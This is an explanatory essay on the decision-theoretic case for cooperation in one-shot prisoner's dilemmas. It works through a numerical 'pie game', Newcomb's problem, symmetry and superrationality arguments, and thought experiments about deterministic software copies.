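# The decision-theoretic case for cooperating instead of taking a larger share

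## Why is taking a larger share a prisoner's dilemma?

The decision-theoretic case for cooperation is an argument that a person or group should often increase the total that everyone shares instead of its own part, even when nobody will ever reciprocate. The argument draws on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes, and on a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed at the RAND Corporation in 1950, now called the prisoner's dilemma.

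The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the world as full of people with different values, each of whom can use resources to increase the total size of the pie or their own share of it. All of them would much prefer a world in which the resources went into increasing the total, and Christiano thought this gave each of them good reasons to cooperate. He appealed partly to the veil of ignorance, which means judging a rule as if you did not know which position you will occupy. Behind the veil, you should expect to receive some of the gains from a larger pie. He used the prisoner's dilemma to explain the basic intuition.

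The paragraph appears to come from Christiano's *Against moral advocacy*, a June 2013 post on his blog Rational Altruist. The post argued that changing society's long-term values would not be an especially desirable goal for altruists, even if they could do it. Zach Stein-Perlman quoted the paragraph in *Considerations for growing the pie*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. He and some friends had been comparing projects that grow the pie with projects that increase their friends' share, and had at first mostly missed the general reasons against increasing the share. Stein-Perlman's examples of growing the pie include preventing a takeover by AI systems or by people, research on decision theory, and work on coordination problems. He also gives more ordinary reasons that would hold even if the decision theory failed, such as that most people approve of projects that benefit most people and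 that your friends may turn out to be wrong about what matters.

Christiano approached the problem through a series of questions. Should you make a confederate much worse off for your own gain if the confederate can do the same to you? What if the confederate is a perfect copy of you, created X seconds ago and living independently since? How large must X be before you defect? What if the confederate has no such opportunity, or if you can see the confederate's choice before making your own? Christiano thought that such cases challenge simple accounts of decision theory. He also said that he would often cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma "without a realistic hope of reciprocation", and suspected that the same reasoning applies, perhaps more strongly, to groups.

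### Dominance and equilibrium

In the usual story, two accomplices are held in separate cells, and a prosecutor makes them the same offer. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor has to settle for token sentences on a firearms charge. Each prisoner is better off confessing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both stayed silent than if both confessed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* credits the name and the version with prison sentences to Albert Tucker, who wanted to make Flood and Dresher's idea accessible to an audience of psychologists.

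A prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Game theorists say that defecting dominates cooperating because it does better against every possible move by the other player. A player using this argument does not have to guess whether the other is honest, clever or selfish, or even know the other's payoffs.

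A Nash equilibrium is an outcome from which no player can gain by changing only its own move. Mutual defection is the only one in a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Some theorists held that a game's equilibria are its natural solutions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Flood and Dresher seem to have been interested in their puzzle because they saw it as a counterexample to this view.

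The payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma need not be selfish. Two charities, each wholly devoted to its own cause, can face one over donors or influence, and by pursuing their causes rationally, both can end up achieving less for them than if they had cooperated. The dilemma depends only on how each player ranks the outcomes according to its own aims, so it does not require a common scale for comparing a gain for one cause with a loss for another.

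Christiano's remark that everyone would prefer a world of larger pies covers only half of the definition of a prisoner's dilemma. It doesn't establish whether taking a larger share is the better option for each group individually, which depends on the payoffs.

### The pie game

Suppose two groups each hold 5 units of some resource, and each can either grow the total or take from the other. Growing adds 4 units to the total, 2 for each group. Taking adds nothing but moves 3 units from the other group to the taker. The groups choose at the same time, and neither cares about the other's holdings for their own sake.

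If both grow, each has its original 5, plus 2 from its own growth and 2 from the other's, which makes 9. If both take, each gains 3, loses 3, and is left with 5. If one takes while the other grows, the taker has 5 + 2 + 3 = 10 and the grower has 5 + 2 − 3 = 4.

| | The other group grows | The other group takes |
|---|---|---|
| **You grow** | 9 for you, 9 for them | 4 for you, 10 for them |
| **You take** | 10 for you, 4 for them | 5 for you, 5 for them |

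A group gets 10 by taking and 9 by growing if the other group grows, and 5 by taking and 4 by growing if the other group takes. Taking therefore dominates growing. But each group gets only 5 if both take and would get 9 if both grew, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

If you grow instead of taking, you give up 3 units and get back 2, so you lose 1. The other group receives 2 units of growth and keeps the 3 you would have taken, so it gains 5. These amounts are the same in both columns of the table, so they don't depend on what the other group does, which makes the game easy to work with. In many other prisoner's dilemmas, the amount you lose by cooperating depends on what the other player does.

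The temptation in the pie game comes entirely from the 3 units that belong to the other group. The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguished free riders, who benefit from what others contribute, from foul dealers, who benefit themselves by hurting others. A group that sat idle would be a free rider, since it would still collect 2 units from the other's growth. But even a selfish group does better by growing than by idling, because growing brings it 2 more units and it gives up only the chance to take. Taking is foul dealing, since it leaves a lone grower with less than it started with.

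Many decision theorists regard dominance as a complete argument for taking, but others disagree because they have a different view of what makes an act the best available. Under causal decision theory (CDT), you choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. You treat whatever your act cannot influence as fixed, even if you do not know what it is, and weigh the possibilities by how likely they are. In the pie game, you cannot influence the other group's simultaneous choice. Let *q* be the probability that it grows. Growing then gives you an expected 9*q* + 4(1 − *q*), or 4 + 5*q*, and taking gives you 10*q* + 5(1 − *q*), or 5 + 5*q*. Taking is better by 1 for every value of *q*, so CDT favors taking, as dominance does.

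Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you choose the act with the highest expected value given that you do it. The calculation is the same as before, except that *q*, the probability that the other group grows, may have one value given that you grow and another given that you take. If your choice is no evidence about theirs, the two values are equal and taking still wins by 1. If your choice is good evidence about theirs, as it would be if the other player were a copy of you, growing can win instead.

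Evidential decision theory (EDT) has an obvious weakness. People who visit the doctor often are more likely to be ill, so the theory seems to recommend staying away, even though that doesn't make anyone healthier. Because of cases like this, many philosophers insist that choices should be judged by what they cause. Defenders of EDT reply that people who already know their symptoms learn nothing more about their health from deciding to make an appointment.

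### When taking is not a dilemma

Most real resources have more than two claimants. Suppose each of *n* groups can either grow the total by *G*, which all *n* split equally, or take *t* from the others, who share the loss equally. A group gets *G*/*n* from its own growth or *t* from taking. These gains don't depend on what the others do, so taking dominates only when *t* exceeds *G*/*n*. If everyone grows, each group gains *G*, because it gets *G*/*n* from each of the *n* groups. If everyone takes, each group gains *t* and loses *t*, for a net gain of zero. Every group therefore does better when all grow than when all take, as long as *G* is above zero.

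Christiano's opening claim is not enough to establish a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone can prefer a world of growth without there being one. If there are still two groups and 4 units of growth, but a taker gets only 1.5 units, then growing dominates because it brings a group 2. A group that cares only about its own holdings will therefore grow, without any argument from copies or veils of ignorance. The decision-theoretic case is needed only when *t* is above *G*/*n*.

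Adding groups can create a prisoner's dilemma. If *t* is still 1.5 but four groups share the same 4 units of growth, each grower keeps only 1 unit of what it adds, so taking dominates. In the original game, where *t* is 3, going from two groups to ten raises what a group gives up by growing from 1 to 2.6, while the combined gain to everyone else rises only from 5 to 6.6. (The difference between that gain and what the grower gives up is always 4, the growth itself.) This assumes that each group's benefit shrinks as more groups share it. But a mathematical result or a vaccine recipe may be worth 2 units to each group however many use it, in which case *G* rises in proportion to *n* and adding groups doesn't change the temptation to take.

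Whether the groups face a prisoner's dilemma also depends on their sizes. Suppose two groups split growth in proportion to what they already hold, and one holds 8 of the 10 units. That group gets back 3.2 of every 4 units it adds, which is more than the 3 it could take, so it should grow even if it is entirely selfish. The small group gets back only 0.8, so it should take. This is not a prisoner's dilemma either, and people who think their own faction is large should check whether they are in one before looking for unusual reasons to be generous.

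In a middle case, growth needs everyone. If a group growing alone achieves nothing, while two groups growing together add 8 units, mutual growth still yields 9 each and mutual taking 5 each, but a lone taker now gets 8 and the grower is left with 2. You do better by growing if you expect the other group to grow (9 against 8), and by taking if you expect it to take (5 against 2). Game theorists call this structure a stag hunt, after a fable about two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare apart. It has two equilibria, and the players need to trust each other to reach the better one. A player who thinks the other equally likely to grow or take should still take, for an average of 6.5 against 5.5, so cooperation can still fail. But a stag hunt differs from a prisoner's dilemma because a selfish player has a good reason to cooperate with someone reliable. In the pie game, a selfish player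 who is certain that the other group will grow still does better by taking, which yields 10 instead of 9.

In the experience of one commenter on *Considerations for growing the pie*, the people who come out furthest ahead work at enlarging their own slice while persuading everyone else that growing the whole pie is virtuous. The payoffs give them a reason to do this, since a taker gains 5 from the other group's decision to grow. The commenter suggested looking for mechanisms that prevent people from confiscating pies, such as free-software licenses, which stop a project leader from shutting out the developers once the work is done. Such a license lowers *t*. If it brings *t* below 2, the two groups no longer face a dilemma, and neither has to rely on the other's virtue.

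### Production and appropriation

Economists have studied much the same choice under other names. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) traces it back to Vilfredo Pareto, who in 1906 divided human effort into producing or transforming goods and appropriating goods that others have produced. To the best of Garfinkel and Skaperdas's knowledge (*Economics of Conflict*, 2006), Trygve Haavelmo was the first economist to model the choice, in 1954, but his model had no discernible effect on the profession. Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman later led the revival of this research. *The analytics of continuing conflict* (Hirshleifer, 1988) argues that rational and self-interested people, groups or nations weigh, at the margin, peaceful production against efforts to seize what others control.

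"On the margin" means that each side in these models decides how much to spend on appropriation, whereas a group in the pie game must put everything into one option or the other. This spending only counters the other side's spending. In a common formula, a side's chance of winning is its own spending divided by the total spending of both. If each side spends 1, each has a chance of one half. If each spends 10, each still has a chance of one half, but together they have spent 18 more units on weapons or lawyers that cancel out. Neither side can safely spend nothing, because the other could then win outright with even a small outlay.

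The formula includes a loss that the pie game leaves out, because real appropriation uses up resources. In the game, taking only transfers them, so the only loss from mutual taking is the forgone growth. If each act of taking also destroyed 1 unit of the victim's holdings, mutual taking would leave each group with 4 instead of 5. You would still lose 1 by growing, which would give the other group 6. Taking would still dominate. Skaperdas and Vaidya argue that such losses are large even without open fighting, and that the costs of conflict considerably exceed the usual estimates of what economies lose through the distortions of taxes and trade barriers. They also allow that some taking grows the pie a little. Rival employees who compete for a promotion may produce more for their firm, and litigation sometimes uncovers the truth.

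This literature is mostly about how laws, norms and states limit appropriation among self-interested parties. Christiano asks about cases where those restraints fail.

### Playing once and playing again

A more familiar reason to cooperate is that the players will meet again. Suppose that after each round of the pie game there is a probability *p* of another round, and that the other group plays Grim trigger, which means it grows until you take once, then takes in every later round. If you take now, you gain 1 unit, because you get 10 instead of 9. In every later round you get at most 5 instead of 9, a loss of at least 4. The expected number of later rounds is *p*/(1 − *p*), so growing is better when 4*p*/(1 − *p*) exceeds 1, which happens when *p* is above one fifth. Under these conditions, two selfish groups can sustain cooperation without caring about each other or holding unusual beliefs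 about how their choices are related.

Robert Axelrod made the point famous in the early 1980s with two tournaments in which computer programs played the repeated dilemma against one another. Tit for Tat, a program that cooperates on the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move, won both. In the first tournament, the top eight places went to the eight programs that were never the first to defect.

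Repetition does not guarantee cooperation, though. Permanent mutual taking is still an equilibrium of the repeated game, as are many mixtures of cooperating and taking. And if the players know which round will be the last, the standard argument for cooperation fails. They take in the last round because no later round depends on what they do. Since they will take in the last round regardless, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. This reasoning requires the players to be very confident in each other's rationality, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that real people in long games of fixed length behave much as they do in open-ended ones until the final few rounds.

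People respond to the prospect of further play, even when the other player is a machine. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, had subjects play an indefinitely repeated dilemma against robots that they knew to be following Grim trigger, which defects forever once the other player has defected. Cooperation in the first round rose with the probability that the game would continue, and overall cooperation was higher than the theory of selfish play predicted. Some subjects went back to cooperating after they had defected, which is pointless against Grim trigger, and subjects who did better on a measure of cognition made this mistake less often. Part of the extra cooperation therefore looks like confusion, and it would be rash to treat it as a sign that people have seen a deeper reason to cooperate.

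The one-shot game removes all of these incentives. The groups play once and never meet again, no third party learns what they did, and they can't sign a contract beforehand. Hardly any dealings between real groups are like this, so our intuitions about the game may mislead us, because a habit of cooperating that helps in repeated play may feel just as compelling where it no longer helps. In the one-shot game, you lose 1 unit by growing and never get it back, so any reason to grow has to come from something other than the other group's response.

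## Should you cooperate with a perfect copy of yourself?

Suppose the other player in the pie game is a perfect copy of you. It runs the same decision process on the same inputs, and you do not value its payoffs for their own sake. You sit in separate rooms and will never meet again. The payoffs have not changed, so growing still leaves you 1 unit worse off whatever the copy does. But you now know that the other player will do whatever you do, which you could not know about a stranger.

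### The symmetry argument

The argument for growing runs as follows.

1. The copy runs the same decision process as you, on the same inputs.
2. The same process gives the same output whenever it has the same inputs, so either you both grow or you both take.
3. The outcomes that pay 10 to one player and 4 to the other therefore cannot occur. You will get either 9 or 5.
4. You should choose the act that goes with the best outcome that can occur.
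5. You prefer 9 to 5, so you should grow.

The first step is true by definition. The second holds only if the process is deterministic, since two copies that each tossed a coin could act differently. The third follows from the second. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth, because you can be certain that the copy will match you and still deny that you should choose on that basis.

The mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport made the argument in 1966, but he did not press it strongly and later supported another resolution of the dilemma. The game theorist Ken Binmore, in a review of Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*, calls the argument "the Symmetry Fallacy" and credits Rapoport with inventing it. In 1977 the philosopher Lawrence Davis gave a sympathetic account of a similar argument, in which the two prisoners are alike because both are rational.

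The best-known version comes from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, a collection that includes his June 1983 column for *Scientific American*. Hofstadter did without copies. His players know that all of them are excellent reasoners, that each will decide by reasoning alone, and that everyone else knows this too. If reasoning settles what to do, he argued, it must settle it the same way for everyone, just as two schoolchildren in different states will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. So either all the players will cooperate or all will defect. Each of them does better if all cooperate, and Hofstadter concluded that a rational player cooperates. He called such players superrational. They take into account that the others are superrational as well, and that the others are taking the same thing into account. (Most of the friends on whom he tried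 the game defected.)

Hofstadter knew that many people would hear this as a belief in voodoo, as if one player's thoughts could influence another's. He asked readers to imagine a pile of sealed envelopes with other people's answers to the division problem. You have written 49, but you check your work and change it to 39. This changes your opinion of what the envelopes contain, but not the answers inside them. Likewise, a player who is inclined to defect and is then persuaded to cooperate should revise her view of what equally good reasoners have done. Hofstadter thought this held even if their choices were already in front of her in sealed envelopes.

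Hofstadter's players must be very confident in one another, as he found when he argued with the mathematician Bob Wolf. Wolf imagined twenty former classmates, each alone with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, they all get $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. Refraining seemed obvious to Hofstadter, but Wolf said he would push. Hofstadter then noticed that doubt reinforces itself in this game. If you waver a little, the others are probably wavering too, which gives you a reason to waver more. Even a fairly small doubt can make pushing the better choice. If each of the other nineteen independently has more than about an 11 percent chance of pushing, the chance that none of them pushes is below one in ten, and you do better on average by taking the certain $100. Perfect copies avoid this problem because each can be sure that the others will refrain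 if it does.

### Dominance and Newcomb's problem

The case for taking is the same dominance argument as in the ordinary game. You can't influence what the copy does, and learning that it thinks exactly as you do doesn't change that, so you still get 1 unit less by growing than by taking.

Among philosophers, the best-known example of this clash is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick popularized in 1969. You face a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and you may take either the opaque box alone or both. A very reliable predictor has already forecast your choice. It put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted you would take both.

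Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, whichever choice people make. Those who take only the opaque box get $990,000 on average, and those who take both get $11,000. EDT therefore favors taking one box. CDT favors taking both, because the money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and the second box adds $1,000 either way. Gary Drescher strengthened the case for two boxes by imagining a friend who can see into the opaque box. You know without asking that this friend would advise you to take both, because you get $1,000 more that way whatever the opaque box contains.

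Philosophers remain divided. The Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem* reports a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 39.0 percent favored taking both boxes and 31.2 percent favored taking one. In a similar 2009 survey, the figures were 31 and 21 percent, and many of the remaining respondents said they did not know the problem well enough to answer.

In *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, Steven Brams (1975) described the prisoners' dilemma as a "symmetricized" version of Newcomb's problem. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, David Lewis (1979) argued that the two are the same problem. He began with a dilemma that uses the payoffs from Newcomb's problem. Each of two prisoners can take $1,000 or leave it, and each gets $1 million if and only if the other leaves the thousand. In Newcomb's problem, you get the million if and only if someone predicts that *you*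 will leave the thousand. Lewis removed this difference in stages.

Lewis pointed out that the prediction does not have to come before your choice, as long as your choice has no effect on it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, provided the million depends on some process that *could* be used to predict you. The ideal process is a simulation, in which someone puts a replica of you into a replica of your situation and watches what it does. The replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate or a pattern of bits in a computer, and even a poor likeness can have some predictive value. The most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament, such as your fellow prisoner. If the other prisoner serves as your replica, you get your million if and only if they leave the thousand, which is the dilemma Lewis started with.

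The pie game fits this pattern. Each player gets at least 4 units, plus 1 for taking and 5 if the other player grows. The 1 unit corresponds to the thousand dollars in the transparent box, and the 5 units to the million.

Lewis also worked out how reliable the replica has to be before the two ways of reasoning lead to different choices. Its reliability is the average of two probabilities: that it matches you if you take the small prize, and that it matches you if you leave it. Let *r* be the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one. EDT favors leaving the small prize when the reliability is above (1 + *r*)/2. For prizes of a thousand dollars and a million, this threshold is 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. In the pie game *r* is one fifth, so the threshold is 0.6. A perfect copy has a reliability of 1, which is above both thresholds.

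Lewis would take the thousand in both problems, "no matter how much alike the two partners may be". He reasoned that taking it would leave him better off, since the other prisoner's choice does not depend on his. He wanted to stop people from dismissing Newcomb's problem as too far-fetched to matter, not to persuade them to cooperate. He pointed out that prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life".

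The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez among the philosophers who deny that the two puzzles are the same. One difficulty is that a player who is certain the other will make the same choice no longer regards payoffs of 10 and 4 as possible, and a game with only two possible outcomes seems to lack the four payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Lewis's low threshold partly answers this objection, because at a reliability of 0.7 all four outcomes in the pie game can still happen, and EDT and CDT already recommend different choices. But the objection still applies in full when the other player is a perfect copy.

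### Deterministic software twins

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds the case of perfect copies the most convincing reason to think CDT is wrong. In his version, you are a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. The authorities make a perfect copy of you, separate the two of you by a large distance, and expose you both, in simulation, to exactly the same inputs, such as a room with a whiteboard and some markers. Each of you can either send the other $1 million or take $1,000.

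CDT favors taking the thousand because you cannot causally influence the copy, which is too far away for even a signal traveling at the speed of light to reach it before it chooses. Carlsmith nonetheless thinks taking the thousand is crazy. Unless a computer malfunctions, both systems will press the same button as a matter of logical necessity, so you will end up with a million if you send the million and a thousand if you take the thousand.

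Carlsmith illustrates this with the whiteboards. If you want some words to appear on your copy's whiteboard, you can just write them on your own. If someone offered you ten million dollars to make the two boards differ, you would fail, however you reasoned. You could succeed by fetching some real dice, but then you and your copy would no longer have the same inputs. He concludes that you can control some events you cannot cause, at least in the sense of control that matters for deciding what to do.

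This sort of control would extend to the past. Suppose the copying happens on Monday and both systems choose on Friday. On Monday there was already a fact about what the program would do with Friday's inputs, even if nobody had worked it out. Your choice on Friday doesn't change anything that was true on Monday. But if you send the million, it will always have been true that Monday's program, given those inputs, sends the million. You could check this afterwards by running an untouched copy stored on Monday. Carlsmith admits that it is very strange to call this control. He argues that ordinary choice in a deterministic world is just as strange, because the past has already fixed the future, yet people still regard their future as up to them. Someone who thinks free choice is compatible with determinism therefore needs a reason to accept control over their own future but reject control over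 the copy.

Carlsmith also objects that the expected payoffs CDT compares are not what a player should expect to get. Suppose a player in the pie game is 99 percent sure that her copy will take. By the causal calculation, growing is worth 4.05 and taking is worth 5.05. But she knows that anyone who grows against a perfect copy gets 9, so 4.05 is a bad forecast of what she will have if she grows. A defender of CDT can answer that 4.05 measures what growing would bring about, given what she now believes about the copy, and was never meant as a forecast. That answer is consistent, but accepting it means giving up the natural idea that the value of an act is what you should expect to have after doing it.

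The central idea is older than Carlsmith's example. Leslie (1991) imagined a universe in two halves, with an exact double of himself in the other half. If he wants a bird killed there, he only has to throw a stone the right way here. He called this "quasi-causing" and granted that it is not true causation, but held that it is just as good for making sure things get done. He thought Lewis's 1979 paper hinted at these conclusions, but that Lewis failed to accept where his own points led.

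Nate Soares, an AI researcher, agrees with Carlsmith that you should cooperate with the copy. He thinks the apparent magic comes from using the word "you" for a single physical system. If the same algorithm is running in two places and has observed the same things in both, he says, there is no further fact about which one is you. In his view, both bodies move when you act, and the distance between them adds no mystery.

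Soares also distinguishes a whole person from the part that makes a particular decision. Two people on opposite sides of a room may face a stag hunt, do the same simple calculation about it, and both hunt the stag. The calculation determines what both of them do, so neither controls the other. If the same two people tried to draw identical pictures, they would fail, because each drawing would depend on many details in which they differ. To cooperate, they need to share only the process that makes the decision, not a whole mind. Carlsmith replied that the case would still feel magical to him because he identifies with his full self, and he suspected that much of their remaining disagreement was about the best way to talk.

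The two do agree on what to do against a perfect copy. But if you are both copies, as Soares describes it, why should you count only one copy's payoff? Choosing to grow instead of take adds 4 units to the combined holdings whatever the other player does, so a player who counted both payoffs equally would grow even without the symmetry argument. To preserve the dilemma, we have to suppose that one algorithm acts in both rooms while each instance wants the units that arrive in its own room. That seems coherent, since a person who wants to be rich could have a duplicate with the same ambition, and each would want the money in their own bank account.

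### Is the player free to differ?

Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, compares arguments like this to a question his mother used to ask when he misbehaved: what if everybody behaved like that? As a child he thought her logic was faulty, because "I am not everybody; I am just me." He finds the same error in Kant's categorical imperative and in Spinoza, who wrote that if reason recommended treachery to one man, it would recommend it to all. Binmore thinks people who make the symmetry argument confuse what will happen with what a player is free to do. Two rational players may well do the same thing, but each is still free to act differently from the other. A player who compares only 9 with 5 therefore leaves out the outcome in which she takes while the other player grows.

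This is a serious problem for Hofstadter's version. Standard game theory implies that rational players will act alike in the pie game, because both will take. Hofstadter needs the stronger claim that if you grew, the others would grow too, and their rationality doesn't guarantee that. Suppose taking is rational. If you grew, you would be making a mistake, and your rational opponents would still take, much as the boy would still write 39 if the girl carelessly wrote 49. To rule this out, Hofstadter would have to show that growing is rational, which is what he set out to prove.

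A perfect copy is different because it also makes your mistakes. If you take a larger share for a bad reason, the copy does too, for the same reason. Lewis noted in passing that two players can be alike because they are prone to the same sorts of irrationality. This helps the symmetry argument, because you can predict that the copy will choose as you do without first settling which choice is rational.

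Binmore has a second argument that does apply to copies. In *Game Theory*, Binmore (2007) argues that Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor is contradictory because it assumes that Alice moves after Bob, that Bob knows what she will choose, and that she has more than one choice. Binmore thinks no game can meet all three conditions. If Bob's move depends on hers, taking one box is no longer dominated. If he moves without knowing hers, taking one box is dominated, but then his move does not depend on her choice. The parallel claim about copies would be that if your choice can differ from the copy's, you should take the larger share, and if it cannot, you are not playing a prisoner's dilemma.

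Someone who favors growing loses little by accepting the second possibility. You still have to press one of two buttons, and you get 9 if you press the one for growing. If game theorists would prefer to reserve the name "prisoner's dilemma" for games in which the players can choose differently, this game needs another name, but the advice stays the same. Binmore himself sees nothing paradoxical in Alice playing differently in different games.

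Being matched with a copy also doesn't seem to deprive you of a choice. Suppose a deterministic program can have either 9 units or 5, and there is no other player. Its code already fixes which it will pick. If this means that the program has no choice, then no deterministic agent ever has one, and decision theory applies to none of them. If the program does have a choice, it still has one when someone runs the same code elsewhere.

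### Supposing the impossible

A reader of Carlsmith's example raised a more technical objection. Suppose both twins have taken the thousand. You could tell one of them that if it had sent the million, its twin would have done the same, and it would now be rich. You could also tell it that its twin would still have taken the thousand, and it would now have nothing. Given its code and inputs, the program was certain to take the thousand, so supposing that it sent the million is a contradiction. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so both claims follow. On this view, the symmetry argument is right to exclude the outcomes in which the twins differ, but it should also exclude one of the two in which they agree, because that outcome is equally inconsistent with the program.

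If this objection works, it works equally well against dominance reasoning, which relies on the claim that you would get 4 by growing while the copy takes. A program certain to take will never grow. The objection would also apply to a deterministic agent acting alone. A chess program examines dozens of moves that it will not make, and we don't usually consider this reasoning from contradictions. It treats its move as undecided, works out what would follow from each option, and picks the best. Its code determines the result in advance, but does so through these comparisons.

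People reason sensibly from impossible suppositions in arithmetic as well. Before Hofstadter's schoolgirl has finished dividing 507 by 13, she thinks that the answer may be 49 or 39, and that the boy in the other state will get the same answer she does. The answer cannot be 49, but her thought is still reasonable because it concerns how the two calculations are related, and she does not yet know the result of either.

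The objection also assumes that the program is certain to take, which the program does not know when it is deciding. Soares illustrates the problem with including such a fact. Suppose you can choose a cookie or a bonk on the head, and the description states that you will choose the bonk. You can make the description false by choosing the cookie, and it does not specify what happens if you do. *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (Gaifman, 1999) proposes a general rule against this sort of circular reasoning. It argues, by analogy with how logicians handle paradoxes about truth, that a coherent theory of rational choice has to block paradoxical self-referring reasoning, and it discusses Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma from that point of view.

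None of this shows which of your two remarks to the twin was correct. In both, you treated the program's output as an open question. In the first, you treated the outputs in the two rooms as a single unknown, so that supposing a change in one meant supposing a change in the other, while in the second you treated them as separate unknowns. For a perfect copy, the first treatment looks better, because if you suppose that the program returns "grow" in one room and "take" in the other on identical inputs, you are no longer supposing that both rooms run the same code. But that is an argument about which impossible supposition is more useful for making decisions, and logic alone does not settle it. Someone like Lewis, who wants to know only what his own act causes, can keep the two unknowns separate without making a logical error.

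### Caring about the copy

Many people feel that they should cooperate with a copy of themselves, and some of them may feel this because they would be fond of it. Growing leaves you with 1 unit less than taking and gives the other player 5 more. So if you value each of the copy's units more than a fifth as much as your own, growing is better for you whatever the copy does, and there is no dilemma. Anyone who finds the symmetry argument convincing should therefore check whether it would still convince them if they felt no affection for the copy.

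The argument doesn't depend on the copy's payoff, since the 9 and the 5 are both yours. This is why Carlsmith stipulates that his AI system cares nothing for copies of itself. Such indifference is hard to feel, though. *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes it easier by replacing the sympathetic fellow prisoner with an AI system that only wants the universe to contain more paperclips and that feels neither pleasure at gaining them nor pain at losing them. In a true dilemma, according to the essay, it seems right to defect even if the other player cooperates. A fair test of the symmetry argument is to imagine caring as little about the copy as about that AI system, and ask whether you would still rather have 9 than 5.

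You and your copy face a dilemma only if each of you wants something for itself, such as its own money or survival. If you want a disease cured, so does your copy, and neither of you minds which one does it or who holds the money in the meantime. If the units are also equally useful to the cause in either room, you should both grow, because that makes the total larger.

### When copies need to act differently

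The symmetry argument depends on comparing outcomes in which everyone does the same thing. But some games have good outcomes only when the players do different things.

In the pie game, copies gain nothing by randomizing. If each independently grows with the same probability *p*, each can expect 5 + 4*p* units, which is highest when *p* is 1, so both should always grow. If the payoff for a lone taker rises from 10 to 16 and the other payoffs stay the same, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but each copy can now expect 5 + 10*p* − 6*p*² units. This is highest when *p* is five sixths, where each expects about 9.17 units, slightly more than the 9 each would get if both always grew. Both copies should therefore follow the same rule, under which each takes about one time in six.

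Hofstadter's more extreme example is the Platonia dilemma, which he named after an imaginary oil trillionaire. Twenty leading rational thinkers each get a letter with the same offer. Each may send a free telegram within 48 hours. If exactly one telegram arrives, its sender wins a billion dollars. Otherwise, nobody wins anything. The players may not contact one another or share the prize. If all twenty make the same choice, they all lose, whether or not they send telegrams.

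Hofstadter's solution is for each player to roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if one particular face comes up. If everyone sends with probability *p*, the chance of exactly one telegram is 20*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹, which is highest when *p* is 1/20. There is then about a 38 percent chance that somebody wins, so each player has just under a 2 percent chance of winning, worth about $19 million on average. If the players tossed coins instead, the chance of exactly one telegram would be about 1 in 52,000.

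Nineteen rolls out of twenty mean that you shouldn't send a telegram, and Hofstadter reported that many people ask why they should obey. You can't win without sending one. If the other nineteen players abide by their dice, there is a 38 percent chance that none of them sends a telegram, in which case sending yours wins you the billion. This is the dominance argument again, because sending a telegram never leaves you worse off and sometimes leaves you much better off. Hofstadter replied that if you ignore the die after a bad roll, you had never really decided to abide by it. For players who doubt their own willpower, he suggested a button that rolls the die and acts on the result irrevocably. But a player with plenty of willpower may still want a reason to abide by a bad roll. One reason is that nearly all the others have had a bad roll too, and if she decides to send a telegram anyway and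 they reason as she does, about twenty telegrams will arrive and nobody will win.

The dice have to be independent, which is a problem for perfect copies. If the twenty players are identical deterministic programs that each "roll" by computing a pseudorandom number from the same starting value, they all get the same number. One time in twenty they all send telegrams, and otherwise none of them does, so no one ever wins. They need something that differs from room to room. A physical die in each room would work. A number on each door, from 1 to 20, would be better, because they could all follow the rule that only the player in room 1 sends a telegram. Someone would then always win, and a player who had not yet looked at her door would have a 5 percent chance of winning instead of 2 percent. But the door numbers give the players different inputs, so once they have read them, they are no longer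 perfect copies.

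## How much can the copy differ before you should defect?

Outside a thought experiment, copies would start to differ at once, since one might get the chair by the window while the other has a headache. Christiano asked how many seconds a copy can live independently before you should defect against it. If you reason evidentially, the answer depends on how strongly your choice is still evidence about the copy's choice, and time apart is a poor measure of that. A copy that left ten years ago will still agree with you about 507 divided by 13, while one that left this morning may already want something else for lunch.

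### The threshold in the pie game

Let *a* be the probability that the other player grows given that you grow, and *b* the probability that it grows given that you take. Growing is then worth 4 + 5*a* and taking is worth 5 + 5*b*, so growing is better when *a* − *b* exceeds 1/5.

The correlation, *C*, is *a* − *b*. It is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 if your choice is no evidence of what the other player will do. The threshold is 1/5 because you lose 1 unit for certain by growing, and you gain 5 units if the other player grows instead of taking.

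Suppose the other player matches your choice 90 percent of the time, whichever choice you make. If you grow, you get 9 with probability 0.9 and 4 with probability 0.1, for an average of 8.5. If you take, you get 5 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1, for an average of 5.5. *C* is 0.8, far above the threshold. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) considered an opponent of this kind in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* and thought it prudent to cooperate, in answer to the objection that people seldom meet identical copies of themselves. Growing and taking are both worth 7 at a match rate of 60 percent, the break-even figure that Lewis's formula gave.

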